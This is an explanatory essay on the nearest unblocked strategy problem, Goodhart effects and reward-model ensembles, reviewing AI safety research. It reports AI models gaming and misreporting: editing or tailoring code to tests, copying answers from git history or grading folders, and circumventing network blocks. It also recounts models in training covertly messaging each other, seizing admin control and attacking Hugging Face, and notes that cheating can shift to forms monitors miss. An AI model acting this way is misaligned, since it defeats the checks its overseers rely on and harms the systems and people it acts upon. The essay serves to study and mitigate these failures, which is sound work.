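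The gridworlds were tiny, and the experimenters had placed a side effect in each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. They used four tasks and one randomly generated auxiliary reward instead of 30. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with what they describe as modest overhead. A single reward can be enough there because careless movement destroys patterns all over the map, which affects almost any goal.

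### Low measured impact, high real impact

AUP doesn't measure harm directly, so an agent can try to keep the measured change small while causing a large one. The gridworlds included some ways of doing this. In Correction, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the agent compares only the next moment, disabling the switch now seems to make little difference. With the experiment's discount rate and a single auxiliary reward for staying on, the measured change is 1, although disabling the switch gains the agent about 250 units of future reward. The remedy is for the agent to simulate disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps, which leaves it running, and compare this with doing nothing throughout, which leaves it switched off. This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead and has an accurate model of what will happen.

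An agent penalised for differences from a world in which it never acted has an incentive to offset its effects. It could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have done anyway. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the present moment, so leaving the rescued vase alone incurs no penalty. But if the agent has already started a process that will do damage later, and the penalty missed it at the time, letting the damage happen also counts as doing nothing and incurs no further penalty.

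Armstrong has described a harder case, in which the agent builds a second agent. An obedient helper would greatly increase what the first agent could achieve, so the penalty for gains would apply. But the helper could instead pursue V on its own and hold the first agent back just enough to keep every Qᵢ at the level it would have had anyway. The measured impact would then be close to zero however much the helper did. Looking further ahead doesn't solve this by itself, because the penalty still measures only the first agent's prospects. Designers could count the helper's abilities as well, but they would need a definition of "helper" with no loopholes. A capable agent would have an incentive to build something that just escapes the definition, which recreates the nearest unblocked strategy problem inside the penalty.

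### Doing without a list of forbidden acts

All three measures are meant to avoid that problem by applying before anyone has identified a bad action. A quantilizer caps the probability of administering cocaine from the start, and a patch that forbids heroin doesn't change that cap. A KL penalty with a high enough β has a similar effect, since cocaine is just as unusual after the patch as before. Each new drug, machine or advertising campaign that a more capable system discovers starts with whatever tiny probability a trusted person would have given it. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates that could do so by increasing deaths from another disease. No one has to forbid this if the trusted policy already gives it a very low probability.

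AUP penalises a different set of plans because its penalty does not depend on how familiar an action is. It would strongly penalise the happiness maximiser's plan to alter human brains, because acquiring the power to do so would change how well the agent could do on almost any reward. Giving one landlady heroin or cocaine might change this very little, so AUP could allow either unless one of the auxiliary rewards depended on her health. A quantilizer based on the behaviour of decent people would almost certainly reject both drugs, but it could accept a far-reaching action that such people take every day.

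## Do trained AI systems search for the nearest unblocked strategy?

The happiness maximiser has a written goal and a growing list of penalties, and it searches for whatever scores highest after the penalties are subtracted. If nobody builds systems like that, the nearest unblocked strategy problem might affect only that design, and developers could avoid it by choosing another.

Christiano came close to this position in the comments under Arbital's article. He read the argument as a reductio against building an AI that pursues an explicit goal. He saw penalties as only one kind of ad hoc proxy for what people value, and thought no such proxy was very promising. He argued that people who want to maximise something they can't define will have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He expected most reasonable researchers to work on designs that could succeed, or that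 fail for subtle reasons.

Yudkowsky struggled to find a claim on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best candidate was his own view that advanced agents will choose actions by their consequences, or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected Christiano to answer that approval-directed agents, which take the actions an overseer would approve of most, don't work that way, and he bet that they would once someone filled in the details of their design. On Yudkowsky's view, then, a process that compares many options and keeps the one that scores best is enough to give an agent the nearest unblocked strategy problem, even without a written goal or a penalty term.

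In 2022 Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, objected more specifically to any design in which a planner searches for the plan an evaluator rates highest. Such a planner is aiming at the rating, so it has a reason to look for plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. A better evaluator makes fewer mistakes, but a wide search can still find the ones that remain, and Turner doubted that anyone could build an evaluator with none. In his example, a mother who wants her child to work hard at school could bring him up to care about hard work itself or about whether she thinks he is working hard. He gains by fooling her only if her opinion is what he cares about.

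Turner therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that searching for high ratings is dangerous, and with Christiano that developers should build something else. His argument would also count against an approval-directed agent that worked by searching for approval. His argument does not establish which kind of "child" today's training methods produce. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They gave it different beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then observed how it acted when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

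### Forbidding an exploit in the instructions

To test for the nearest unblocked strategy problem, researchers have to forbid an exploit and see what the model does next. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because a program usually scores their work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way nobody intended.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the evaluation organisation METR tried plain prohibitions on o3. On one AI engineering task, METR ran the model 20 times with each of several added instructions and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. The rate was 80% both with no added instruction and with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs, a difference of 10 percentage points is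 two runs, so the instructions had no clear effect. The figures don't show whether o3 changed its method.

On another task, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to hack was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. Arbital's explanation for repeated failures was that an agent may not grasp what people mean by a perverse solution. o3 could recognise such a solution when asked, but had proposed it anyway.

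Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared narrow and broad prohibitions in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measured cheating. There were two sets of tasks, one of short, self-contained problems and one of bugs in large software projects.

For the short problems, Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts that all told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to stop and explain the flaw if a test was flawed, rather than tailor its code to pass. They compared prompts in a similar way on the large projects, and separately gave models the option to end the task by asking for human help.

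| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for human help, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for human help, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

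On the short problems, the models had no tools for editing files, so the ban on modifying tests did not rule out any form of cheating available to them. Some models wrote functions that counted their own calls so they could return two different answers for the same input. Others returned an object programmed to equal anything it was compared with. The broader prohibition covered these tricks without naming them, and GPT-5 almost always followed it, but similar wording had much less effect on GPT-5 in large projects.

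The option to ask for help worked better there, although it hardly changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.1. Unlike a penalty, an approved way to stop gives a model a harmless alternative, which matters when no honest solution exists.

Explicitly prohibiting a specific exploit may not be enough to prevent it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested such prohibitions in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one setting, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales, and telling it not to do so cut the rate to nearly zero. In coding tasks with one incorrect test, a ban on writing code to fit particular tests helped less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice because developers won't know every exploit in advance.

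### Closing the route

Developers can also make an exploit impossible instead of asking a model not to use it. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, this worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them, but it did not eliminate the other methods. GPT-5 and o3 had already used each of the four main methods in more than 14% of their cheating, so the cheating that remained does not prove that blocking one method made them switch to another.

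*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. The researchers gave coding agents software projects with one feature removed and asked them to write that feature again. The prompt forbade looking up the original code, but agents found and used it in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in up to 40%. They usually found it in the project's git history, which records earlier versions of the code. When the researchers hid the versions containing the answer in preliminary experiments, the agents exploited the rest of the history.

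*The Verification Horizon* (2026) sorts coding shortcuts into types, including mining a project's history, searching outside sources for a fix, and tampering with the tests. Moving from one part of the history to another stays within a type, so the new shortcut is a close neighbour of the old one. Moving from the history to an online copy changes the type but still means copying an existing answer, whereas rewriting the tests is a different strategy. Wang and colleagues decided they couldn't block the history piece by piece, so they removed all of it, deleted local copies of the code, and cut off internet access while the agents worked.

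Closing a route can also lead an agent to solve the task as intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, but instead discovered a folder of grading data and copied the answers. When Thaman removed access to the folder, the same agent solved the task properly. Across 13 models, a set of such changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of successful solutions. The most effective single change cut the rate by only 41.5%, so most of the exploitation remained when only one kind of route was closed. Thaman's automatic detection relied on known patterns, so it could have missed an unfamiliar replacement exploit.

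### Exploits learned in training

In the examples so far, models found workarounds while acting, with no further training between the prohibition and the next attempt. Reinforcement learning also searches during training, because the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn reward, whether or not the model plans to get around a rule. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in an early training run on one set of coding tasks, about 12% of all attempts and 43% of rewarded attempts used an exposed solution. Training on those rewarded attempts reinforced copying.

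Rogero's example of agents that worked around a block on GitHub, a code-hosting site, comes from the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The developers knew that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, so they removed its links to online copies and its references to other versions. Later in training, agents learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history again. The agents needed the internet for legitimate work, so instead of cutting it off, the developers blocked any command that combined a project's web address with a network tool, and they told the agent that the action was prohibited.

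After this second block, the developers inspected attempts by hand and concluded that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". The sequence fits the nearest unblocked strategy problem up to the second block, but the pattern does not continue after it. One likely reason is that the agents had only a limited number of ways to get a finished answer from the internet, so a rule could cover nearly all of them. In this respect, their situation was more like noughts and crosses than the happiness maximiser's world, where a new drug or machine was always available. The only evidence is one team's inspection of its own model, and the team did not publish rates of reward hacking before and after the block.

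*SWE-Master* (2026) describes an environment that, from the start, blocked the model's attempts to look up solutions with git and returned a warning. When the developers later lifted the restriction, performance fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never learned to use these commands well, so its attempts to cheat did worse than ordinary problem-solving. Early blocking may therefore keep a model from becoming good at an exploit without removing its tendency to try it.

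Patches have worked less well in richer settings. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trains models in simulated social environments and adds constraints as the models find loopholes. Loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds in five environments. Later outputs often scored lower, so the patches reduced the benefit, but many outputs kept the same underlying exploit and changed its wording to fit the new rule, for instance in the environments about pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. Many of the constraints addressed the visible terms of the reward but did not address the underlying mechanism, much as the happiness maximiser's programmers banned one drug at a time.

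An incident at OpenAI in 2026 had more serious consequences. According to Rogero, models in training spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed after a crash in early July, withdrew the models' access, repaired the weaknesses they had used, and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their new method of communication was very similar to the old one, but the attack went well beyond it.

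Training can also determine whether a model obeys a later instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to satisfy its grader by supplying its own test function. It did this 49.8% of the time with the prompt used in training and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) instead uses "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt points to the loophole. Two small models exploited it nearly 100% of the time during training but almost never after the researchers removed that instruction. The method seems to teach models to exploit the loophole only when the prompt points to it, though Rogero notes that its workings are poorly understood and that other research has found gaps in it.

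Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it tried to remove bad behaviour by training on human feedback. Rogero reports that this worked in casual conversations but not in more complex tasks. Penalising only the cheating that a monitor detects can also teach a model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so the measured rate of cheating may fall more than the actual rate.

### Do broad prohibitions improve with capability?

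Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better than a strict reading of Christiano's comment would suggest. Developers train models on scores that a program can check, they add patches, and the models sometimes find close substitutes. But Christiano was describing what a sensible designer would avoid, and the failure of current methods doesn't prove that every alternative will fail. Evidence on whether broad prohibitions generalise better or worse as models become more capable would be more informative.

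A more capable model should understand better what a rule is for, but it may also find more ways around the rule. If better understanding has the larger effect, an instruction such as "don't tailor your code to the tests" will prevent a growing share of the exploits its writer didn't foresee. If the ability to find workarounds has the larger effect, each new model will find exploits that the instruction fails to prevent, as Arbital predicts.

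Existing comparisons mostly measure how often models cheat, not whether they search for the nearest unblocked strategy, and their results conflict. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating by more capable models, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, in which more capable models cheated less overall. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later versions exploited their tasks 32% to 170% more often. Some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so greater ability may explain part of the increase.

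Task difficulty complicates the comparison. Thaman made honest solutions harder while leaving the same shortcuts available, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all the models is. A prohibition that seems to hold on easy tasks may therefore fail when a more capable model receives harder ones.

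A decisive experiment would test several generations of one model family on tasks chosen to be equally hard for each model. Researchers would forbid one exploit, first narrowly and then broadly, and count how often each model used a substitute that neither version named. The closest existing result comes from the short problems in *ImpossibleBench*, where the broad prohibition worked much better on GPT-5 than on the older o3. That favours the view that understanding improves with capability, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the large projects under a similar prohibition.

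## Does uncertainty about the reward hold up under strong optimisation?

In his 2019 post on reward uncertainty, Armstrong claimed that if people account properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Two months later, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski disputed this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He also corrected his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart.

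Demski's intuition is that an average of several nearly right rewards is still only nearly right. It may be closer to the true reward and so withstand more optimisation pressure, but he sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited pressure. He adds that averaging gives an agent only a weak incentive to hedge. Armstrong's left-right robot, for instance, accepted harm under one candidate reward in exchange for a larger gain under the other.

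In the invented example below, the true reward has a weight of 0.4 and two wrong ones have weights of 0.3 each.

| Option | True reward | Wrong reward A | Wrong reward B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0.60** | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 | **0.3** |

The averaging agent picks X, which is worth nothing to people, even though it considers the true reward the most likely candidate. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades value under that candidate against value under the others, but doesn't guarantee that the outcome will have any value under that candidate.

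Demski's first estimate is that the true reward needs a weight above one half to be sure of any influence. Suppose every reward runs from 0 to 1, the true reward has weight w, and some option scores 1 on it. The average for that option is at least w. An option that scores u on the true reward averages at most wu + (1 − w), so the agent can prefer it only if this is at least w, which means

u ≥ (2w − 1) / w

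With w at 0.9, the agent's choice must score at least 0.89 on the true reward. With w at 0.6, this minimum falls to 0.33, and at 0.5 or below there is no guarantee.

This is a worst case, and Demski expects the real situation to be better. The agent gives high weight to candidate rewards that fit what people have said and done, so these candidates should agree about many things. If the two wrong rewards gave X only 0.9 in the example, X's average would be 0.54 and the agent would choose Y. But the candidates agree mainly about plans like those people have already judged. They differ most on unfamiliar plans, which are far more numerous, so an agent searching for the plan with the highest average has a good chance of choosing an unfamiliar one.

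One commenter replied that an uncertain agent would ask people about any plan on which its candidates disagreed. Demski thought this was right for a moderately capable system. But asking uses resources, and at some point the answers stop being worth it. The agent then applies all its optimisation pressure to the remaining mixture of candidates. He added that decision theory does not require an agent to sacrifice one candidate. An agent could instead raise each candidate's score to the power of that candidate's weight and multiply the results, which in the example would give X a score of 0 and Y about 0.49. He suspected that this rule would have its own problems.

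### Steep losses and "stapleclips"

Armstrong answered that the one-half threshold applies only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. He believes human values are fragile, so that losing one important ingredient ruins the whole. Suppose option X lacks such an ingredient and the true reward gives it −10 instead of 0. Its average falls to −3.4, and the agent chooses Y. As with Armstrong's argument about diminishing returns, the designers have to supply this kind of knowledge about the true reward.

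He described the best reward as a smooth version of the minimum of several features, which is low whenever any one of them is low. Since designers don't know which features matter, the agent would use all the plausible ones, with different weights. The average then behaves much like a worst-case rule and is just as sensitive to what counts as plausible. Demski agreed that some extra assumption was necessary. Rather than make one about resources, he preferred to look for one about how much the candidates agree, given that the agent learned them all from the same data. He admitted that this didn't seem quite helpful enough.

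David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-part classification of Goodhart effects, partly agreed with both sides. He agreed with Demski that reward uncertainty alone cannot fix regressional or extremal Goodhart, but defended it for causal Goodhart where there is no adversary. In his example, designers mistake endorphins in the brain for all of human good, and an agent fills the universe with drugged rats. If endorphins count for only half of the reward, and the other half requires something closer to real satisfaction with life, the agent has a reason to look for satisfying lives, since these produce endorphins too. Manheim conceded that with a goal as wrong as this one, the agent might still choose the drugged rats.

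Demski replied with a case in which an agent gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. It has no reason to turn half the universe into each. It might invent a "stapleclip" that counts as both, though one may need more material than a paperclip or staple. If it needs less than twice as much, making stapleclips gives the higher average. If it needs more than that, the agent does better to make only paperclips or only staples and ignore the other goal.

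Manheim accepted this but thought causal mistakes were different, because acting on the real cause of what people want tends to raise all the measures correlated with it, while raising one measure need not affect the cause. He suggested checking this on randomly generated causal networks in which an agent controls some of the variables but cannot observe the goal. Such a test could show how often acting on the real cause raises several candidate rewards at once, which the stapleclip example leaves open.

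### Calibration and realizability

There is a good mathematical argument that Bayesian reasoning should prevent regressional Goodhart. Let m(a) be the expected true utility of action a, given everything the agent has observed, and suppose the agent chooses the action a* with the highest m. The observations determine both m and a*, so the expected true utility of a*, given those observations, is exactly m(a*). The true utility of a* may turn out lower than m(a*), but the agent has no reason to expect it to be lower on average.

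The *AISC team report* gives an example in which each action has a true value between −0.5 and 0.5. The proxy score is the true value plus noise, and the standard deviation of the noise varies between actions, with a mean of 0.3. As the proxy score rises, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back towards zero, because a very high score probably belongs to an action with very noisy scores. An agent that knows these distributions chooses an action with a moderate score.

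A real agent has only an approximation to m, so choosing the action with the highest approximate value brings back regressional Goodhart one level up. The agent could also model its uncertainty about the approximation, but that model would be approximate too. The team hoped the first level of Bayesian reasoning would reduce the damage, but doubted that further levels would help.

Demski therefore asks for calibration. By his definition, an agent is calibrated if nobody can improve its estimates by systematically moving them up or down according to their size. Suppose options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner learns to lower those estimates, so its top choices become options it had rated at about 0.989. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration, because it only moves weight among the hypotheses the agent already has. If none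 of them describes the bias, the agent can keep making the same overestimate even after seeing the error repeatedly. Demski saw a hint of calibration in Armstrong's gridworld robot, which learned that people kept underestimating how many objects they valued.

Calibration depends on experience, so it offers little protection against extremal Goodhart, where the agent meets scores it has rarely or never seen. An agent that is well calibrated on a million ordinary plans could still be badly wrong about the first highly unusual one. To guard against this, the agent would also have to recognise when it lacks the evidence to make an estimate, which researchers treat as a separate property from calibration.

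Guarantees about Bayesian learning also usually require realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski doubts this assumption because an agent is a small part of the world and so cannot contain a complete model of it, and because people may not have an exact utility function for the agent to find. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it collects.

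Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability and offered a way to get it. He would define human preferences as the output of a fixed procedure that applies explicit assumptions about how observations of people bear on their values. The right answer then exists by definition, and the agent only has to consider a large enough set of possibilities. He added that designers needn't foresee every problem, as long as any that came up would count as a problem under the preferences they define. Demski still preferred methods that don't assume realizability, partly because designers might not be able to provide so large a set. Armstrong's definition also doesn't establish whether the procedure produces what people actually want.

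A larger set can also cause problems. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Armstrong's post, pointed out that the model that best predicts a person may be a microscopic physical one with no values in it. If designers rule that model out, the agent may move to the next-best predictor. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem.

Another commenter proposed a weaker condition than realizability. The list need not include people's true preferences, provided that for every plan people would veto, some candidate on the list would veto it too. The minimum rule needs this condition. In the example, it rejects X because one candidate gives X a score of 0. Now add an option Z that scores 0.9 on the first reward and 0.8 on the other two. Suppose all three rewards came from the same records, which omit a side effect that makes Z's true value −10. The average for Z is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.8,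 so both rules choose it.

The minimum rule protects against a shared error no better than the average does. If every candidate overrates a plan by the same amount, both the minimum and the average rise by that amount. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the differences between the scores stay the same.

Demski also argues that defending against adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomness, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. This applies even without a real opponent, since guaranteeing a result across many possible situations is mathematically similar to playing against someone who picks the worst one. He found quantilizers appealing because the more certain their designers are about the goal, the harder they can safely let the agent optimise. On this view, better modelling of uncertainty justifies more optimisation, but never an unlimited amount.

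### When one reward is safe to optimise in place of another

The intuition that any imperfect reward eventually fails has a formal counterpart. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy V and a true reward U "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_V(π) > J_V(π′) and J_U(π) < J_U(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. If no such pair of policies exists, an improvement in V can never reduce U, and the rewards are "unhackable".

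Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward are hackable, because a clean attic scores higher on the proxy than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, they are unhackable. Any set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy includes at least one more of those two rooms, so it is worth at least as much to the owner even if it leaves out the kitchen.

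That changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, because cleaning the attic only half the time makes that gain small enough for the loss in the kitchen to outweigh it.

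Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a set, V and U are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

A policy's expected reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement. Unless V and U define the same direction, some small change to the policy raises V and lowers U. Suppose U gives a weight of 1 to one feature and 0.1 to a second, while V gives the first the same weight and omits the second. A change that adds 0.05 of the first feature and removes 1 of the second raises V by 0.05 and lowers U by the same amount.

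The theorem applies to an average of candidate rewards, and to a minimum taken separately for each action in each state, because both are themselves reward functions. Unless the combined reward ranks policies just as U does, some way of increasing it lowers U. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead takes the worst case over the total value of a whole policy. That worst-case value is not a reward function of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

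Only some restrictions on the set of policies change the answer. Skalse and colleagues tried two, first keeping only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, and then only policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets still contain open regions, so the theorem holds. A finite set has a limited number of comparisons to preserve, so one can alter a reward gradually until two policies tie, and stop before any pair changes places. A useful unhackable proxy that differs from U therefore always exists, unless the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found this exception to the original statement.

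Even if such a proxy exists, the designers may not have found it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for a particular proxy by restricting the set to two policies, a reference policy and the one produced by optimising the repaired proxy. This rules out a switch from the reference policy to a worse one, but doesn't cover the policies in between. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that an agent planning with an inaccurate model of the world can also prefer the worse of two policies, and that in this case even a finite set of policies doesn't ensure that a harmless, useful approximation exists.

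Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to find it. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, but these seldom matter in practice. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change. The theorem therefore supports Demski's claim that a mixture is not safe in principle, but it does not show how much harm to expect from a given amount of optimisation.

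### Ensembles of reward models

Experiments on language models can measure that harm. Developers train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores before optimising. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ that k models give to an answer:

- Mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
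- Minimum: the lowest of R₁ to Rₖ
- Variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

The experimenters used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward to check against. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels and grouped them into ensembles of five. In one condition they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree about that much. They then either picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt (best-of-n) or trained a language model with reinforcement learning.

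With best-of-n, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the true score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The mean still overoptimised when the labels were noisy, meaning that the true score eventually fell as the proxy score rose. This did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

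The five members of each ensemble were far from independent. They started from the same pretrained model and learned from identical data, including the same reversed labels. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. These differences were enough to catch errors due to chance in training. But the 7-billion-parameter model was correct by definition, so the experiment could not reveal errors that this model shared with the ensemble, even if people would have noticed them.

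To let their reward models differ more, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then turned each language model into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

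On ordinary test data the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy in judging summaries of posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed under optimisation. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time in the first two tasks, at every size. Models that shared their pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's top-scoring answers.

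Ensembles of five models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that shared it, and both did better than single models. The minimum did worse overall than the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation. (As in inverse reward design, the minimum requires a common zero point, so the experimenters changed the training to pull every model's scores towards zero.)

Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Eisenstein and colleagues traced these failures to the shared errors. Different random seeds had made the ensemble members more independent, but all were trained on the same text and preference data. A pattern in that data, such as a preference for lists, could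 skew every member's scores in the same direction.

### Newer tests and the effect of shared errors

The choice between the mean and the minimum is partly a matter of degree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that includes both:

−β log(average of exp(−R/β))

The formula gives the mean of the scores when β is very large and approaches their minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty. In the example with options X and Y, the formula ranks X above Y (0.588 to 0.574) when β is 10, and Y above X (0.525 to 0.477) when β is 1.

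Hahami and colleagues point out that the result depends on how accurately the uncertainty is estimated. With five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%, even if the five are a fair sample. They offer theory and no new experiments, so they do not test whether the errors of real reward models are independent.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study that question directly. They divide each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. With J judges whose individual errors are independent and equally large, the error of the mean and the expected disagreement between judges are

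Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges reduces the second term of the first formula but not Var(c), and the shared error doesn't affect how much the judges disagree. A panel can therefore agree closely and still be badly wrong. Analysing the scores alone can't reveal the shared error either, because adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Designers need outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers or people who don't make the same mistakes.

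If the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, then J judges are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab drew four judges from a pool of five models in three families and found that they were worth about 1.5. By this formula the correlation was about 0.56, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1.8. Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which they cite, has a similar result in its title. The real figure could be higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks just like an error that the whole panel shares.

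They also prove a limit on how far search can exploit these errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and v is the variance of the panel's mean error, then picking the best-scoring of K answers inflates the score by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. This limit grows slowly and without bound as K increases. For four judges equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, it rises from 2.1 standard deviations of a single judge's error with 32 answers to 3.5 with 12,500. With four independent judges, it would be only 2.2 even with 12,500 answers. Under these assumptions, Demski is right that a mixture only delays the problem, though independent judges could delay it for a long time and heavier tails could make it appear much sooner.

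Their most direct comparison of the rules used 120 school mathematics problems for the final test. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each, and five judges picked one. The answers were also checked exactly for correctness, so an error shared by all five judges could show up in the results.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 of 120 |
| Mean of five judges | 12 of 120 |
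| Minimum | 13 of 120 |
| Variance penalty | 13 of 120 |
| Perfect selection | 44 of 120 |

The differences between the rules are well within what chance could produce. The full panel did 2.8 percentage points better than a single judge, averaged over all five judges, and it overrated its choices much less. But it missed most of the available correct answers, and choosing pessimistically didn't recover them. The test used a single task and a weak model that got only 3% of its answers right, so it provides little evidence about the most capable systems.

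Other recent methods don't rely only on disagreement between models to detect errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of out-of-distribution answers before choosing the best of n. This could catch an error that every reward model shares if the answer is also unusual, but not a common failing such as excessive length. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a reward both when its models disagree and when human raters do. The raters' disagreement comes from outside the models, but raters can also share a bias. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes its uncertainty from an ensemble or from prompting a language model, and neither source is designed to be independent.

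*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from its own new answers. It measures uncertainty with three copies of one small model, each trained on a different random sample of the same data, so the copies' errors probably overlap heavily too.

### What would settle the matter

None of these experiments used reward models with independent errors, so none tested reward uncertainty at its best. A better experiment would compare two ensembles of equal size and accuracy, one whose members differ only in their random seeds and one whose members come from different developers, with different training text, raters and instructions to raters. The experimenters would optimise against each ensemble at pressures ranging from picking the higher-scoring of two answers to long reinforcement learning,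 and judge the results by checks not used in training.

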